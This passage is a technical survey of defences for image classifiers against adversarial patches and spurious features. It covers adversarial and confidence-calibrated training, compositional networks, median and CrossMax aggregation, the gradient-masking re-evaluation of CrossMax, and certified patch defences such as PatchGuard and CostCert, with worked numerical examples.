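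The protection disappeared when attacks differed from those used in training. The network trained with patches in one fixed place misclassified 3.0% of the traffic signs when the patch stayed there, but 93.9% when it could move. Rao and colleagues also kept every patch out of the centre, so they did not test what happens when a patch covers part of the object. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that none works against all of them.

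The error rates in the table may still be too low. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with random positions, the error against patches at random positions was 18.1% after a search of 100 steps, 37.9% after 500 and 57.2% after 1,000. The 100-step search therefore overestimated accuracy under attack by about 39 points compared with the 1,000-step search, and the error was still rising when the longest search ended.

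A physical sticker is usually less dangerous than these patches because its maker cannot fit it to each image. With a single patch optimised to work on many CIFAR-10 images, the error was 74.8% after ordinary training and 9.1% after training with the four-direction search.

Searching over positions may not be the best use of computing time. When each method had 50 passes per patch, placing patches at random and spending all the passes on their contents reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 35.7%. The four-direction search had reached only 45.1% with more than twice as many passes. On the traffic signs, trying one direction still gave a lower error than random positions, at 10.4% against 20.0%. A designer should therefore try a longer search at random positions before searching over positions.

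Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, learn a distribution of harmful patch positions instead of looking for a single one. They report that training with varied positions drawn from this distribution improves resistance to patches whose position the attacker has optimised. They also found that the distributions were similar for different networks, so an attacker who knows the weak spots of one network has a good idea of where to put a patch to fool another.

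Large pretrained models are too expensive for many designers to train in this way, so it matters whether pretraining itself helps. Cools and colleagues think it does, but their evidence is weak. Their patches hid people from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k in 40.0% of cases and from one they describe as pretrained on the smaller ImageNet in 66.4%. However, they optimised the second model's patch for about a third more steps, and according to Google's description of that model, it was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k before further training on the smaller set. Cools and colleagues also recommend adding creased patterns to training images to make models resistant, but they did not test this.

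### Teaching lower confidence under attack

Standard adversarial training trains a network to predict the correct class with full confidence on every attacked image. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue that the resulting protection doesn't extend to other attacks because high confidence in the correct class can't be sensibly extrapolated beyond the changes seen in training, whereas equal probabilities for all classes can. They therefore trained networks to become less confident as the change to an image grew, so that the system could abstain on attacked images.

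The training attack changes every pixel by at most ε and looks for the highest confidence in any wrong class. If d is the largest change to any pixel and K the number of classes, the target is

target = λ × correct label + (1 − λ) × 1/K for every class, where λ = (1 − min(1, d/ε))^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target confidence fall quickly as d grows. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 100% for an unchanged picture, 41% when d is a tenth of ε, and 10%, the same as for every other class, when d reaches ε. Label smoothing uses a similar mixture but keeps λ constant.

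After training, the researchers chose a confidence threshold that rejected at most 1% of the clean pictures the network classified correctly, then measured the error among the pictures that passed. The attacks were adaptive, meaning they tried to produce wrong labels with confidence above the threshold. The networks had trained only on small changes to every pixel, but two of the tests used local anomalies. In one, the attacker controlled a border three pixels wide, which is 34% of a 32-by-32 picture, and in the other, the attacker could change ten pixels by any amount. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

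| Dataset and training | Clean | Border | Ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ordinary | 2.6% | 78.7% | 83.7% |
| House numbers, adversarial | 2.5% | 33.6% | 73.6% |
| House numbers, confidence-calibrated | 2.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 7.4% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 15.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 66.1% | 23.0% |

The results for house numbers are excellent, but on CIFAR-10 the border still caused errors on two thirds of pictures. Against the small changes used in training, the method did slightly worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an error of 68.4% compared with 62.7%. It also needs unusually thorough testing. On house numbers, the most successful single attack caused an error of 23.6%, but taking the most successful attack for each picture raised this to 39.1%.

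"Confidence-calibrated" is a misleading name, because the method deliberately makes the network underconfident on pictures changed by ε so that it can abstain. If the network still labeled 80% of these pictures correctly, calibrated confidence would be 80%, but the training target is 10%. An attacker who only wants to flood the human reviewers can therefore succeed by causing abstentions rather than wrong labels, and the error rates in the table don't count abstentions as failures.

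The formula would also need changing for stickers. On these two datasets ε was 3% of the range of pixel values, but a sticker can change a pixel by the full range. So every image with a sticker would get a target of equal probabilities, even if the sticker were beside a fully visible banana. A version for patches could reduce the target according to how much of the object the patch hides, similar to CutMix.

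### Retraining the last layer

Stray features, such as a copyright tag that appears mostly in pictures of horses, need a different remedy because they are already in the training pictures. The last layer of a network gives each feature a weight for each class. If the earlier layers have learned to recognise both the horse and the tag, a designer can keep those layers fixed and refit only the last one on a small balanced set, in which the tag is equally common in every class. For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this means refitting about 2 million of its 25.6 million weights.

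Suppose the tag appears in 20% of the horse pictures and 0.1% of the others. If the tag is independent of the other features given the class, its presence adds log 200, or about 5.3, to the log-odds of "horse". In a balanced set where 20% of both groups have the tag, it adds log 1, or zero, and the features that describe the horse contribute as much as before.

Balancing can disturb calibration. If half of the pictures in the balanced set show horses but only one in ten does in use, the refitted layer's log-odds for "horse" will be too high by log 9, or about 2.2. A picture that should get a probability of 50% will get 90%. The designer can subtract 2.2 from the log-odds, or recalibrate on pictures with the class proportions expected in use.

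Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned useful features besides the spurious one, and if someone has identified the spurious feature and can collect images without that association. Retraining also doesn't limit how large a feature's activation can become, so an adversarial patch that imitates a horse's features would be as effective as before.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

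Removing the influence of one spurious feature can make another more harmful. In Li and colleagues' UrbanCars dataset, the background and the extra object each match the car's type in 95% of training pictures. If the two are independent given the type, each adds log(95/5), or 2.9, to the log-odds of the type it suggests. Suppose the car itself adds 2.0 to the log-odds of the right type. When the background suggests the right type and the extra object suggests the wrong one, they cancel out, and the log-odds of the right type are 2.0. If the designer removes the influence of the background, the log-odds fall to −0.9 and the classifier chooses the wrong type.

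| Test picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | +7.9 | +4.9 |
| Only the background is wrong | +2.0 | +4.9 |
| Only the object is wrong | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Both are wrong | −3.9 | −0.9 |

The correction works for pictures with a misleading background. But the classifier now gets pictures with a misleading object wrong with 72% confidence, when it used to get them right with 88% confidence. The object's weight has not changed, but the background no longer offsets it. A real network can do worse, because further training may also increase the object's weight to make up for the lost background.

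Li and colleagues found that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut but increased its reliance on another. Large pretrained models also struggled when several shortcuts were present. They proposed a last-layer ensemble, which has several last layers on top of shared features. Each layer trains on images edited to break one known shortcut, for example by replacing the background. A small classifier estimates which kind of change an image contains, and this estimate is used to weight the layers' outputs.

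Li and colleagues report that the ensemble of last layers reduced several shortcuts together without strengthening any of the others they tested. It takes much less computation than an ensemble of whole networks, but each last layer requires a known shortcut and a way to edit it. A watermark that nobody has noticed would still affect the shared features and could mislead all the last layers. The designer should therefore rerun the tests for every known shortcut after removing one, and check confidence as well as accuracy.

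## Architectures that combine evidence from regions, scales and layers

Training can teach a network to rely less on single regions, but an ordinary architecture does not limit how much one region can contribute. Some architectures impose a limit in the step that combines evidence from different regions, resolutions or layers. None of the designs below comes with a proof that it resists every patch of a given size, so the strength of the evidence that each is robust depends on how hard researchers have tried to break it.

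### Explaining each position by the object or by something in front of it

To build a compositional network, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the convolutional layers of VGG16 and replaced its final layers with a probability model. The model treats the features at each position as a mixture of common patterns, such as a piece of tyre or of window. For class y and the feature vector f_p at position p,

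p(f_p | y) = Σ_k α_pky × p(f_p | pattern k).

The weight α_pky reflects how often pattern k appears at position p in pictures of class y, so in the car model, tyre patterns have higher weights near the bottom. Each class has four sets of weights, roughly one per viewpoint, and the best-fitting set gives the class its score. The network also scales every feature vector to length 1, so a patch can't have more influence just because its features are large.

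An occluder model competes with the object model at every position. Its weights β_k describe how often each pattern appears in pictures that contain none of the objects, and they are the same for every class and position. (The network has five such models and uses the one that fits best.) If π is the assumed chance that something hides a position, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log p(picture | y) = Σ_p max { log [(1 − π) p(f_p | y)], log [π p(f_p | occluder)] }.

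Suppose a lamp post hides a car's front wheel, and π is 0.1. The post's features have a likelihood of 0.0001 under the car model, 0.002 under the bus model and 0.05 under the occluder model. Without the occluder model, this position would add log 20, or 3.0, to the log-odds of "bus" because a post looks slightly more like part of a bus. With the occluder model, the values weighted by π are 0.00009 for the car, 0.0018 for the bus and 0.005 for the occluder. The occluder's value is larger than either class's, so it is used for both, and the position doesn't affect the choice between them.

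This is a slightly different form of the earlier cap on regional evidence, with π in place of ε, the occluder model in place of Q, and a maximum in place of the sum. With ε = 0.01 and the earlier assumption about Q, one region can contribute at most log 99 instead of log 100, which is still about 4.6.

The shared patterns also limit the damage from a badly chosen Q. The object and occluder models mix the same patterns, so the ratio of their likelihoods can't exceed the largest ratio between their weights for any one pattern. For example, if the largest ratio is 40 (a weight of 0.4 in the toaster model and 0.01 in the occluder model) and π is 0.1, a single position can add at most log (9 × 40), or 5.9, to the log-odds of "toaster".

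Kortylewski and colleagues tested the network on photographs of vehicles partly hidden by real objects. The table shows accuracy by how much of the vehicle was hidden, for this network and for an ordinary VGG16 trained with and without pictures that had artificial occluders pasted over them.

| Network | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
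| VGG16, pasted occluders in training | 99.3% | 92.3% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Compositional | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Compositional, pasted occluders in training | 99.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The compositional network, trained without any partly hidden vehicles, did better than a VGG16 trained with many. The last column includes only 73 photographs, so the gap between the two networks trained with pasted occluders is seven photographs. The compositional network also did better in larger tests with artificial occluders. When other objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle, it was 88.4% accurate and VGG16 was 62.2% accurate.

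That version of the compositional network combined features from two depths of VGG16. On the same pictures, a version using only the deeper features was 72.8% accurate, compared with 88.1% for one using only the shallower features. When plain white boxes replaced the occluding objects, the deeper features did better, at 90.1% against 86.3%. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that occluders with intricate outlines disturb deeper features more. Receptive field size probably matters, because each deeper feature depends on a square about 212 pixels wide, compared with about 100 for the shallower ones, so an object in front of the vehicle can affect features well beyond its own outline. The occluder model can discount a disturbed feature, but it can't recover the value the feature would have had without the occluder.

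These results suggest robustness to hidden regions, but the paper reports no confidences. The likelihood treats neighbouring positions as independent although their receptive fields overlap heavily, so it counts the same evidence several times. The resulting probabilities are likely to be overconfident and would need recalibration.

There is less evidence about patches. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested compositional networks with black-box patch attacks, which use no knowledge of a network's internal workings. On vehicles and German traffic signs, the compositional networks resisted patches much better than standard networks with adversarial training, but they had trouble telling similar traffic signs apart. A cap would be expected to cause this trouble, because two speed-limit signs may differ in a single digit, and the model can treat a digit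 that fits poorly as an occluder. An attacker who knew the occluder model could search directly for patterns that fit it badly and fit the wrong class well, which black-box attacks do not do.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A simpler way to limit a region's influence is to leave the regional scores unchanged and replace their average with a median or trimmed mean. The median is the middle score after sorting. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The table applies all three methods to seven invented regional scores, where positive scores favour banana and negative ones favour toaster. The trimmed mean drops one score at each end.

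| Photograph | Regional scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole banana | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Sticker over one region | −15, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −1.90 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Sticker over two regions | −15, −15, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | −4.09 | 0.20 | −2.82 |
| Banana hidden except for its stem | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 4 | 0.51 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

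One bad score can reverse the mean. The trimmed mean tolerates one bad score but not two, because it drops only one score at each end. The median of seven scores stays within the range of the genuine ones as long as no more than three are bad. In the last row, however, only the mean classifies a clean photograph correctly, because the median and trimmed mean discard the good evidence from the stem just as they discard a sticker.

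The median also wastes information when no region is anomalous. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more regions than the mean to be equally precise. A trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the scores at each end needs only about 6% more. The loss can be much greater with many classes. Xiang and colleagues found that most of a ResNet-50's local predictions on ImageNet are wrong even without a patch. The right class often wins because a minority of regions give it high scores, and those scores can have little effect on the median.

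The median of the local predictions fails when more than half of them are corrupted, and a small patch can corrupt that many if the receptive fields are wide. The median is therefore useful mainly in networks like BagNet, whose receptive fields are small enough that a patch can affect only a small share of the regions.

None of the three rules produces a probability on its own. Multiplying the median by the number of regions gives a confidence of 89% for the whole banana and 80% with one region covered, which is a sensible drop for a sticker. But this assumes that the regions are independent, which real ones seldom are, so the designer would have to fit a temperature on held-out pictures.

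### A median filter in front of a transformer

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, apply a median to pixels instead of scores. Their filter replaces each pixel with the colour z that minimises

Σ_j w_ij × ‖z − x_j‖,

where x_j are the colours in a small window around pixel i. Because the formula adds distances and not squared distances, one extreme pixel has little effect, as with an ordinary median. The weight w_ij is larger for pixels that are close to pixel i, similar to it in colour, or prominent in the transformer's attention map. The filter does this with windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and averages the three results, giving most weight to the window whose pixels agree best. The system then classifies many copies of the filtered picture that each show only one strip or block, and takes a vote.

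The researchers put one to four adversarial patches in the corners of ImageNet images. Smoothed-ViT, their main comparison, uses the same kind of vote without the filter.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the picture | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One, 4% of the picture | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The patches in the last two rows cover the same total area, but the filter gained 15 points against four small patches and only 1.4 against a single large one. The size of the filter's windows probably explains the difference. A patch covering 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture is about 22 pixels wide, and one covering 4% is about 45. A window 7 pixels wide reaches only three pixels from its centre, so in the middle of either patch it contains only patch pixels. There the filter can smooth the patch's fine pattern but can't replace it with the real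 picture. It can bring in real pixels only along the edges, and a large patch has less edge relative to its area.

Khanal and colleagues report that the colour and attention weights both helped against the patches they used. Removing the colour weight lowered accuracy under attack by 4.8 points, and removing the attention weight lowered it by 3.4. Both weights may still help an attacker in other cases, because the pixels most similar in colour to a corrupted pixel are often other corrupted pixels in the same patch, and adversarial patches can attract a transformer's attention. The paper reports no attack designed to get through the filter. An attacker who included the filter in the search for a patch could look for broad, smooth shapes that a median leaves unchanged.

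The clean accuracies in the paper are hard to interpret. Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy is 85.1% in the row for one 1% patch and 67.5% in the row for one 4% patch, although the number and size of patches should not affect accuracy on images without patches. Comparing the two systems within a row is safer than comparing these figures with those from other studies.

Khanal and colleagues also report results on two medical scans. An ordinary transformer mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. On a brain scan with an imaging artefact, Filtered-ViT reduced errors from 85% to 58%. Each comparison uses only one scan, and the paper doesn't explain what varied between trials, so the results illustrate accidental anomalies but don't measure how often the filter helps. The paper doesn't report calibration for these scans or for ImageNet.

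### Blurring the most influential concepts

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) blurs the parts of a picture that seem to influence the classifier most. The method takes pictures that the classifier assigns to one class and uses a technique called CRAFT to split the classifier's internal features into a few recurring components, or concepts, such as a texture or a part of an object. It ranks these concepts by how much of the variation in the prediction each one accounts for. For a new picture, the defence takes the two highest-ranked concepts for the predicted class, finds the 5% of pixels where each is most active, blurs those pixels and classifies the picture again.

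The test compared the defence with PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image in turn and can certify some of its predictions as robust. Both were tested with a ResNet-50 on ImageNette. Accuracy under attack was measured only on images where the patch had changed the undefended network's prediction.

| Defence | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
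| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-Based Masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

PatchCleanser must be given the largest patch size to expect. Mehrotra and colleagues say their method does not have this requirement, but the share of pixels it blurs has a similar effect. When they blurred the top 1% of pixels for each concept, or at most 2% of the picture, accuracy against 3% patches was 52.1%. Blurring 10% for each concept raised it to 97.9%, but clean accuracy dropped to 95.6%. At the standard setting, the defence blurs at most 10% of the picture, so it would leave part of any larger patch untouched.

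The most influential concepts in an ordinary photograph usually belong to the object, so the defence blurs some of the best evidence. This does little harm on ImageNette, whose ten classes include a fish, a church and a petrol pump, because almost any other part of the object identifies it. The defence would be a poor choice for scans in which the diagnosis depends on one small lesion.

The high accuracies in this test show only that the defence recovers the label from patches made without regard to it. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the defence could manipulate the concepts, and they leave such attacks to future work. For instance, a patch might spread its influence over five or six concepts, so that the top two cover only part of it. The results also do not measure the confidence of the recovered label.

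### Votes from several layers

Regions are not the only sources of evidence a network can combine. An ordinary network computes its answer from its last layer, so a change that corrupts the last layer corrupts the answer, even if earlier layers still carry good evidence for the right class. Li, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *DeepConsensus*, gave the earlier layers a vote. At each layer, their network transforms the features at every position and adds them up into one summary. It compares the summary with a learned prototype for each class and takes a weighted sum over the layers:

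score of class c = Σ_l w_l × cos(summary_l, prototype_lc).

Each layer also has a spare prototype that belongs to no class, so a summary unlike any of the classes can match that one instead. The cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, lies between −1 and 1, so no layer can add more than its weight w_l to any class's score, however extreme its features are.

The limit applies to layers but not to regions. Each summary is a sum over positions, so one region with very large feature values can still determine its direction, and a sticker can do this in every layer at once. Networks with DeepConsensus handled shifted, enlarged, noisy and blurred pictures of digits, clothing and other small objects better than the same networks without it. They also required larger changes from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to the whole picture that alters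 the label. The researchers did not test patches or calibration.

### Several resolutions and the CrossMax rule

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, build on the same idea by adding several resolutions and replacing the weighted sum with a rule meant to withstand an attacker. They shrink a 32-by-32-pixel picture to 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, enlarge the copies to the original size, and stack all four versions, so the network receives 12 numbers per pixel instead of the usual three. Every version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. An attacker has to find a change that works at all four resolutions and under every random variation.

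They also trained a small classifier on the features of each layer of a ResNet152. When they attacked the network's final answer with a change too faint to notice, most of these classifiers still gave the right class, and only those on the last few layers switched to a wrong one. Attacks on early layers left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. An ensemble of one network's own layers might therefore resist an attack that changes the final layer's answer, as long as the layers with wrong answers don't outvote the rest.

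CrossMax combines the class scores of several predictors, which can be layers or networks, in three steps. First, it subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting value across predictors from all the values for that class. Finally, it takes the median over predictors for each class, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of different quality. The table shows an invented example with three predictors, in which an attacker has fooled the third. Each cell lists the values for banana, toaster and mug, in that order.

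| Predictor | Raw scores | Predictor's highest subtracted | Class's highest subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −2 |
| B | 5, 0, 3 | 0, −5, −2 | 0, −5, 0 |
| C (fooled) | 2, 20, 1 | −18, 0, −19 | −18, 0, −17 |
| Combined | Mean: 3.7, 7.0, 1.3 | – | Median: 0, −3, −2 |

The mean gives toaster because of a single score of 20, while CrossMax and a plain median of the raw scores both give banana. But in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments with ten networks, when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to about 0% with either the mean or the plain median and stayed above zero with CrossMax. When the changes were half as large, accuracy was 22% with both of CrossMax's subtractions and 4% with neither.

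CrossMax can score all classes equally even when its predictors agree completely. If all three predictors gave banana, toaster and mug scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first subtraction would leave 0, −3 and −4 in every row, and the second would turn every number into zero. Real layers differ enough to make exact ties unlikely, but the gaps between the combined scores still reflect disagreement between predictors as well as evidence for the classes. Applying softmax to these scores would therefore not give a trustworthy confidence, and adjusting a single temperature could not fix this. A designer who wants to use CrossMax's labels would do better to calculate confidence another way, perhaps from the share of predictors that agree with the label.

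### Gradient masking and the lower figures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their system with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, again allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. Their best version kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best published result on CIFAR-100 at the time was 42.7%. The paper also lists a lower CIFAR-100 figure, 37.3%, after the second of two attacks run in sequence. Attacks with larger changes also produced pictures that people could recognise as the wrong class, such as a pear divided into two apples, which the researchers took as a further sign of robustness.

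Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluded that most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. As mentioned earlier, a defence that masks gradients hides the slope that most attacks follow but leaves the harmful changes in place.

The CrossMax example shows how this can happen. The median for toaster is −3, which comes from predictor A. Raising predictor B's toaster score from 0 to 0.1 leaves the median at −3, so an attack that follows the slope gets no indication that raising the score further would help. But raising it to 5 would lift the median to zero, level with banana. The random noise and shifts also hinder the attack, because they change the slope each time it is calculated. An attacker can deal with the noise by averaging the slope over many random draws. To get around the median, the attacker can replace it with an ordinary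 mean during the search, then try the result on the real system.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely, partly because of a comparison of CrossMax with and without its two subtractions. But that comparison used standard attacks, so the subtractions may have improved the result by hiding the gradient rather than by making the ensemble harder to fool.

The first results of the re-evaluation were wrong. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's altered picture instead of the original. The limit of 8 brightness levels therefore applied to each round separately. The total change was about 16 levels after two rounds and about 31 after four, and could reach 160 after 20. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the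 mistake. The table includes the corrected figures.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best version, AutoAttack (Fort and Lakshminarayanan) | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Before the adaptive attack (Zhang and colleagues) | 62% | 48% |
| After the adaptive attack, corrected (Zhang and colleagues) | 11% | 14% |
| Stronger version, adaptive attack (Fort) | – | over 20% |

Fort objects that the re-evaluation used a weak demonstration version of the defence. His own figure of over 20% is preliminary and comes from a different model and attack, so it doesn't contradict the 14%. Both are less than half of the original 48% and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained network at the time.

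He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed altered pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the model had. This is fair for those two pictures, but two examples with a restricted choice of labels can't explain a loss of more than half the accuracy. The outcome also fits an earlier pattern. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

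### What faint changes reveal about stickers

All these tests of CrossMax let the attacker change the whole picture but limited the change to each pixel. A sticker covers only part of the picture but can change the pixels there by any amount, so the 72% and 11% results don't show how well the system would resist one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan list other kinds of attack as future work.

The multi-resolution input is probably less useful against stickers than against faint noise. In the smallest version of a CIFAR picture, each pixel summarises a block of 8 by 8 original pixels. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel largely cancels out within a block. A sticker 8 pixels wide fills a block if it lines up with one, and remains visible at every resolution. Agreement between layers may also be weaker protection against stickers. Faint changes left the earlier layers' predictions mostly intact,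 but a sticker with a toaster's edges and textures gives those layers real evidence for "toaster". If most layers predict "toaster", taking their median won't help. A designer could check this easily by pasting stickers onto pictures and recording each layer's prediction separately.

Gradient masking is a concern for every design in this section that selects a maximum, a median or the highest-ranked concepts. In a compositional network, once the occluder model scores higher than the object model at a position for every class, small changes there no longer affect the choice between classes, so the gradient there is no guide to improving an attack. An attacker can avoid this simply by replacing the maximum during the search with the sum used in the original cap, (1 − ε)P + εQ, which has some slope nearly everywhere, and then testing the finished patch on the unmodified network. A designer should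 run the same attack from many starting positions and random patterns before trusting the accuracy measured under a standard patch attack.

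## Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

An attack can show that a defence fails, but even a long search that finds no successful patch does not prove that none exists. A certificate proves, for a single picture, that no patch within a stated limit can change the label the defence returns.

Most of these proofs share the assumptions that Xiang and colleagues set out in PatchGuard. The attacker can replace the pixels of one square region with anything, and the square can be anywhere in the picture, including on top of the object. The attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender knows only the square's maximum size. This also covers smaller patches and other shapes that fit inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of its pixels unchanged.

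A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. It has 37,249 possible positions, and the number of ways to colour it has about 7,400 digits. No test can try them all, so the proofs rely on the pixels outside the patch.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on accuracy under the worst patch, whereas accuracy under any particular attack is an upper limit. If a defence has 60% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy against the best known attack, its worst-case accuracy is between the two.

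A certificate does not cover two stickers, or one larger than the limit. It can also guarantee something the designer doesn't want. Suppose a classifier labels a healthy scan "healthy", with a certificate against 32-pixel patches. If a 20-pixel lesion is added to that scan, the certificate guarantees that the label stays "healthy". Certificates therefore suit tasks in which no detail small enough to fit inside the patch should decide the answer.

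### Counting the positions a patch can reach

The first certified defence against patches calculated the possible range of every value in the network, layer by layer, a technique called interval bound propagation. Xiang and colleagues list it as computationally infeasible for ImageNet. Small receptive fields allow a much simpler argument. If each local feature depends on a square r pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

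w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

positions in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the version of BagNet with 17-pixel squares, the squares start 8 pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch gives w = 48/8 = 6. It can affect 36 of the 676 positions, or about 5%. In an ordinary ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32, which gives w = 17. That network has only 7 positions in each direction, so the patch can affect all 49 of them and the count proves nothing.

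Clipped BagNet limits every local score. If each score must lie between 0 and 1, the patch can subtract at most 36 from the true class's total and add at most 36 to a rival's, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 72. A tighter limit makes the proof easier but discards some real evidence.

For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, removes the w-by-w window with the highest total for that class and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the largest remaining total. The scores do not need an upper limit, because an attacker gains nothing from an enormous score if PatchGuard removes the window that contains it.

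The proof takes one line. For a wrong class, let t be the evidence outside the window that the patch can affect, e the evidence inside it, and e′ the evidence in the window that the defence removes. The defence always removes the window with the highest total, so e′ is at least as large as e, and the remaining evidence is

t + e − e′ ≤ t.

A patch therefore can't raise a wrong class's score above the evidence for that class in the rest of the picture. The most an attacker can do against the true class is reduce its evidence inside the patch's window to zero. The defence then removes a second window, which contains genuine evidence. The proof succeeds if, for every patch position, the true class's remaining evidence exceeds t for every other class.

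Suppose a strip has ten positions and a patch can affect two neighbouring ones. Every position gives 2 to banana, the true class, and 1 to toaster. The patch takes 4 from banana's total of 20 and the defence removes another 4, leaving 12. Toaster cannot get more than 8, so the proof succeeds. If every position instead gave 1.6 to toaster, the defence would still classify the clean picture correctly, by 16 to 12.8. But with a patch, the totals could be 12 for banana and 12.8 for toaster, so the proof fails. Many correctly classified pictures do not get a certificate because the true class loses evidence to both the patch and the defence.

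### Votes from narrow bands

Derandomised smoothing limits the patch's influence without changing the network's filters. It blanks out all but one narrow vertical band of the picture and counts the classifier's predicted label as one vote. It repeats this for a band starting at every column, wrapping around from the right edge to the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes. It then returns the label with the most votes.

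*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses bands 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, which touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. The attacker therefore controls at most 50 votes. Moving one vote from banana to toaster cuts banana's lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. The table applies this rule to two invented photographs of a banana.

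| Votes for banana, toaster and mug | Lead | Banana and toaster after the worst patch | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 40, 34 | 110 | 100 and 90 | Succeeds |
| 130, 60, 34 | 70 | 80 and 110 | Fails |

The proof can fail even when no patch could change the answer. The rule assumes that all 50 bands the patch touches originally voted for banana and that the patch can switch them all to toaster. A finer test counts the original votes of the touched bands separately for each patch position. If the votes in the second photograph are spread evenly, the patch touches about 29 votes for banana and 13 for toaster wherever it is. Banana then keeps 101 votes and toaster gets at most 97, so the photograph passes.

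Smoothed ViT uses the same vote but replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A transformer can leave out tokens that are completely blank, which saves computation and prevents the blank area from affecting the prediction.

The votes are also local evidence, so PatchGuard's rule works on them. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues added it to a vote among transformer predictions, certified accuracy on ImageNet against 32-pixel patches rose from 41.0% to 43.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.9%. They mention that other researchers have called the extra guarantee "brittle" because it depends on choosing the right window size in advance.

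### Keeping the right label among the top few

Some systems, such as a shopping app that suggests products matching a photograph, show several labels. For these, a certificate can guarantee that the true label stays among the first k. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard can provide such certificates, but they compare the true class with each rival separately, which greatly overestimates how many votes the attacker has.

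The second photograph in the table shows the problem. If the patch touches 50 bands that voted for banana, banana keeps 80 votes. Toaster could rise from 60 to 110, and mug could rise from 34 to 84. Each would overtake banana, so the separate comparisons cannot rule out third place for banana. But the attacker has only 50 votes in total and can't give all 50 to both classes. With 1,000 classes, comparing each one separately amounts to assuming that the attacker has 999 × 50 = 49,950 votes.

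Zhou and colleagues' method, CostCert, starts from the votes that the patch cannot touch and calculates the fewest votes an attacker would need to push the true label out of the top k. To put banana third, the attacker must bring both toaster and mug level with it, which takes 20 votes for toaster and 46 for mug. The total of 66 is more than the 50 that the attacker has, so banana is certain to stay in the top two. Other patch positions touch fewer of banana's votes, so the attacker would need more votes to succeed.

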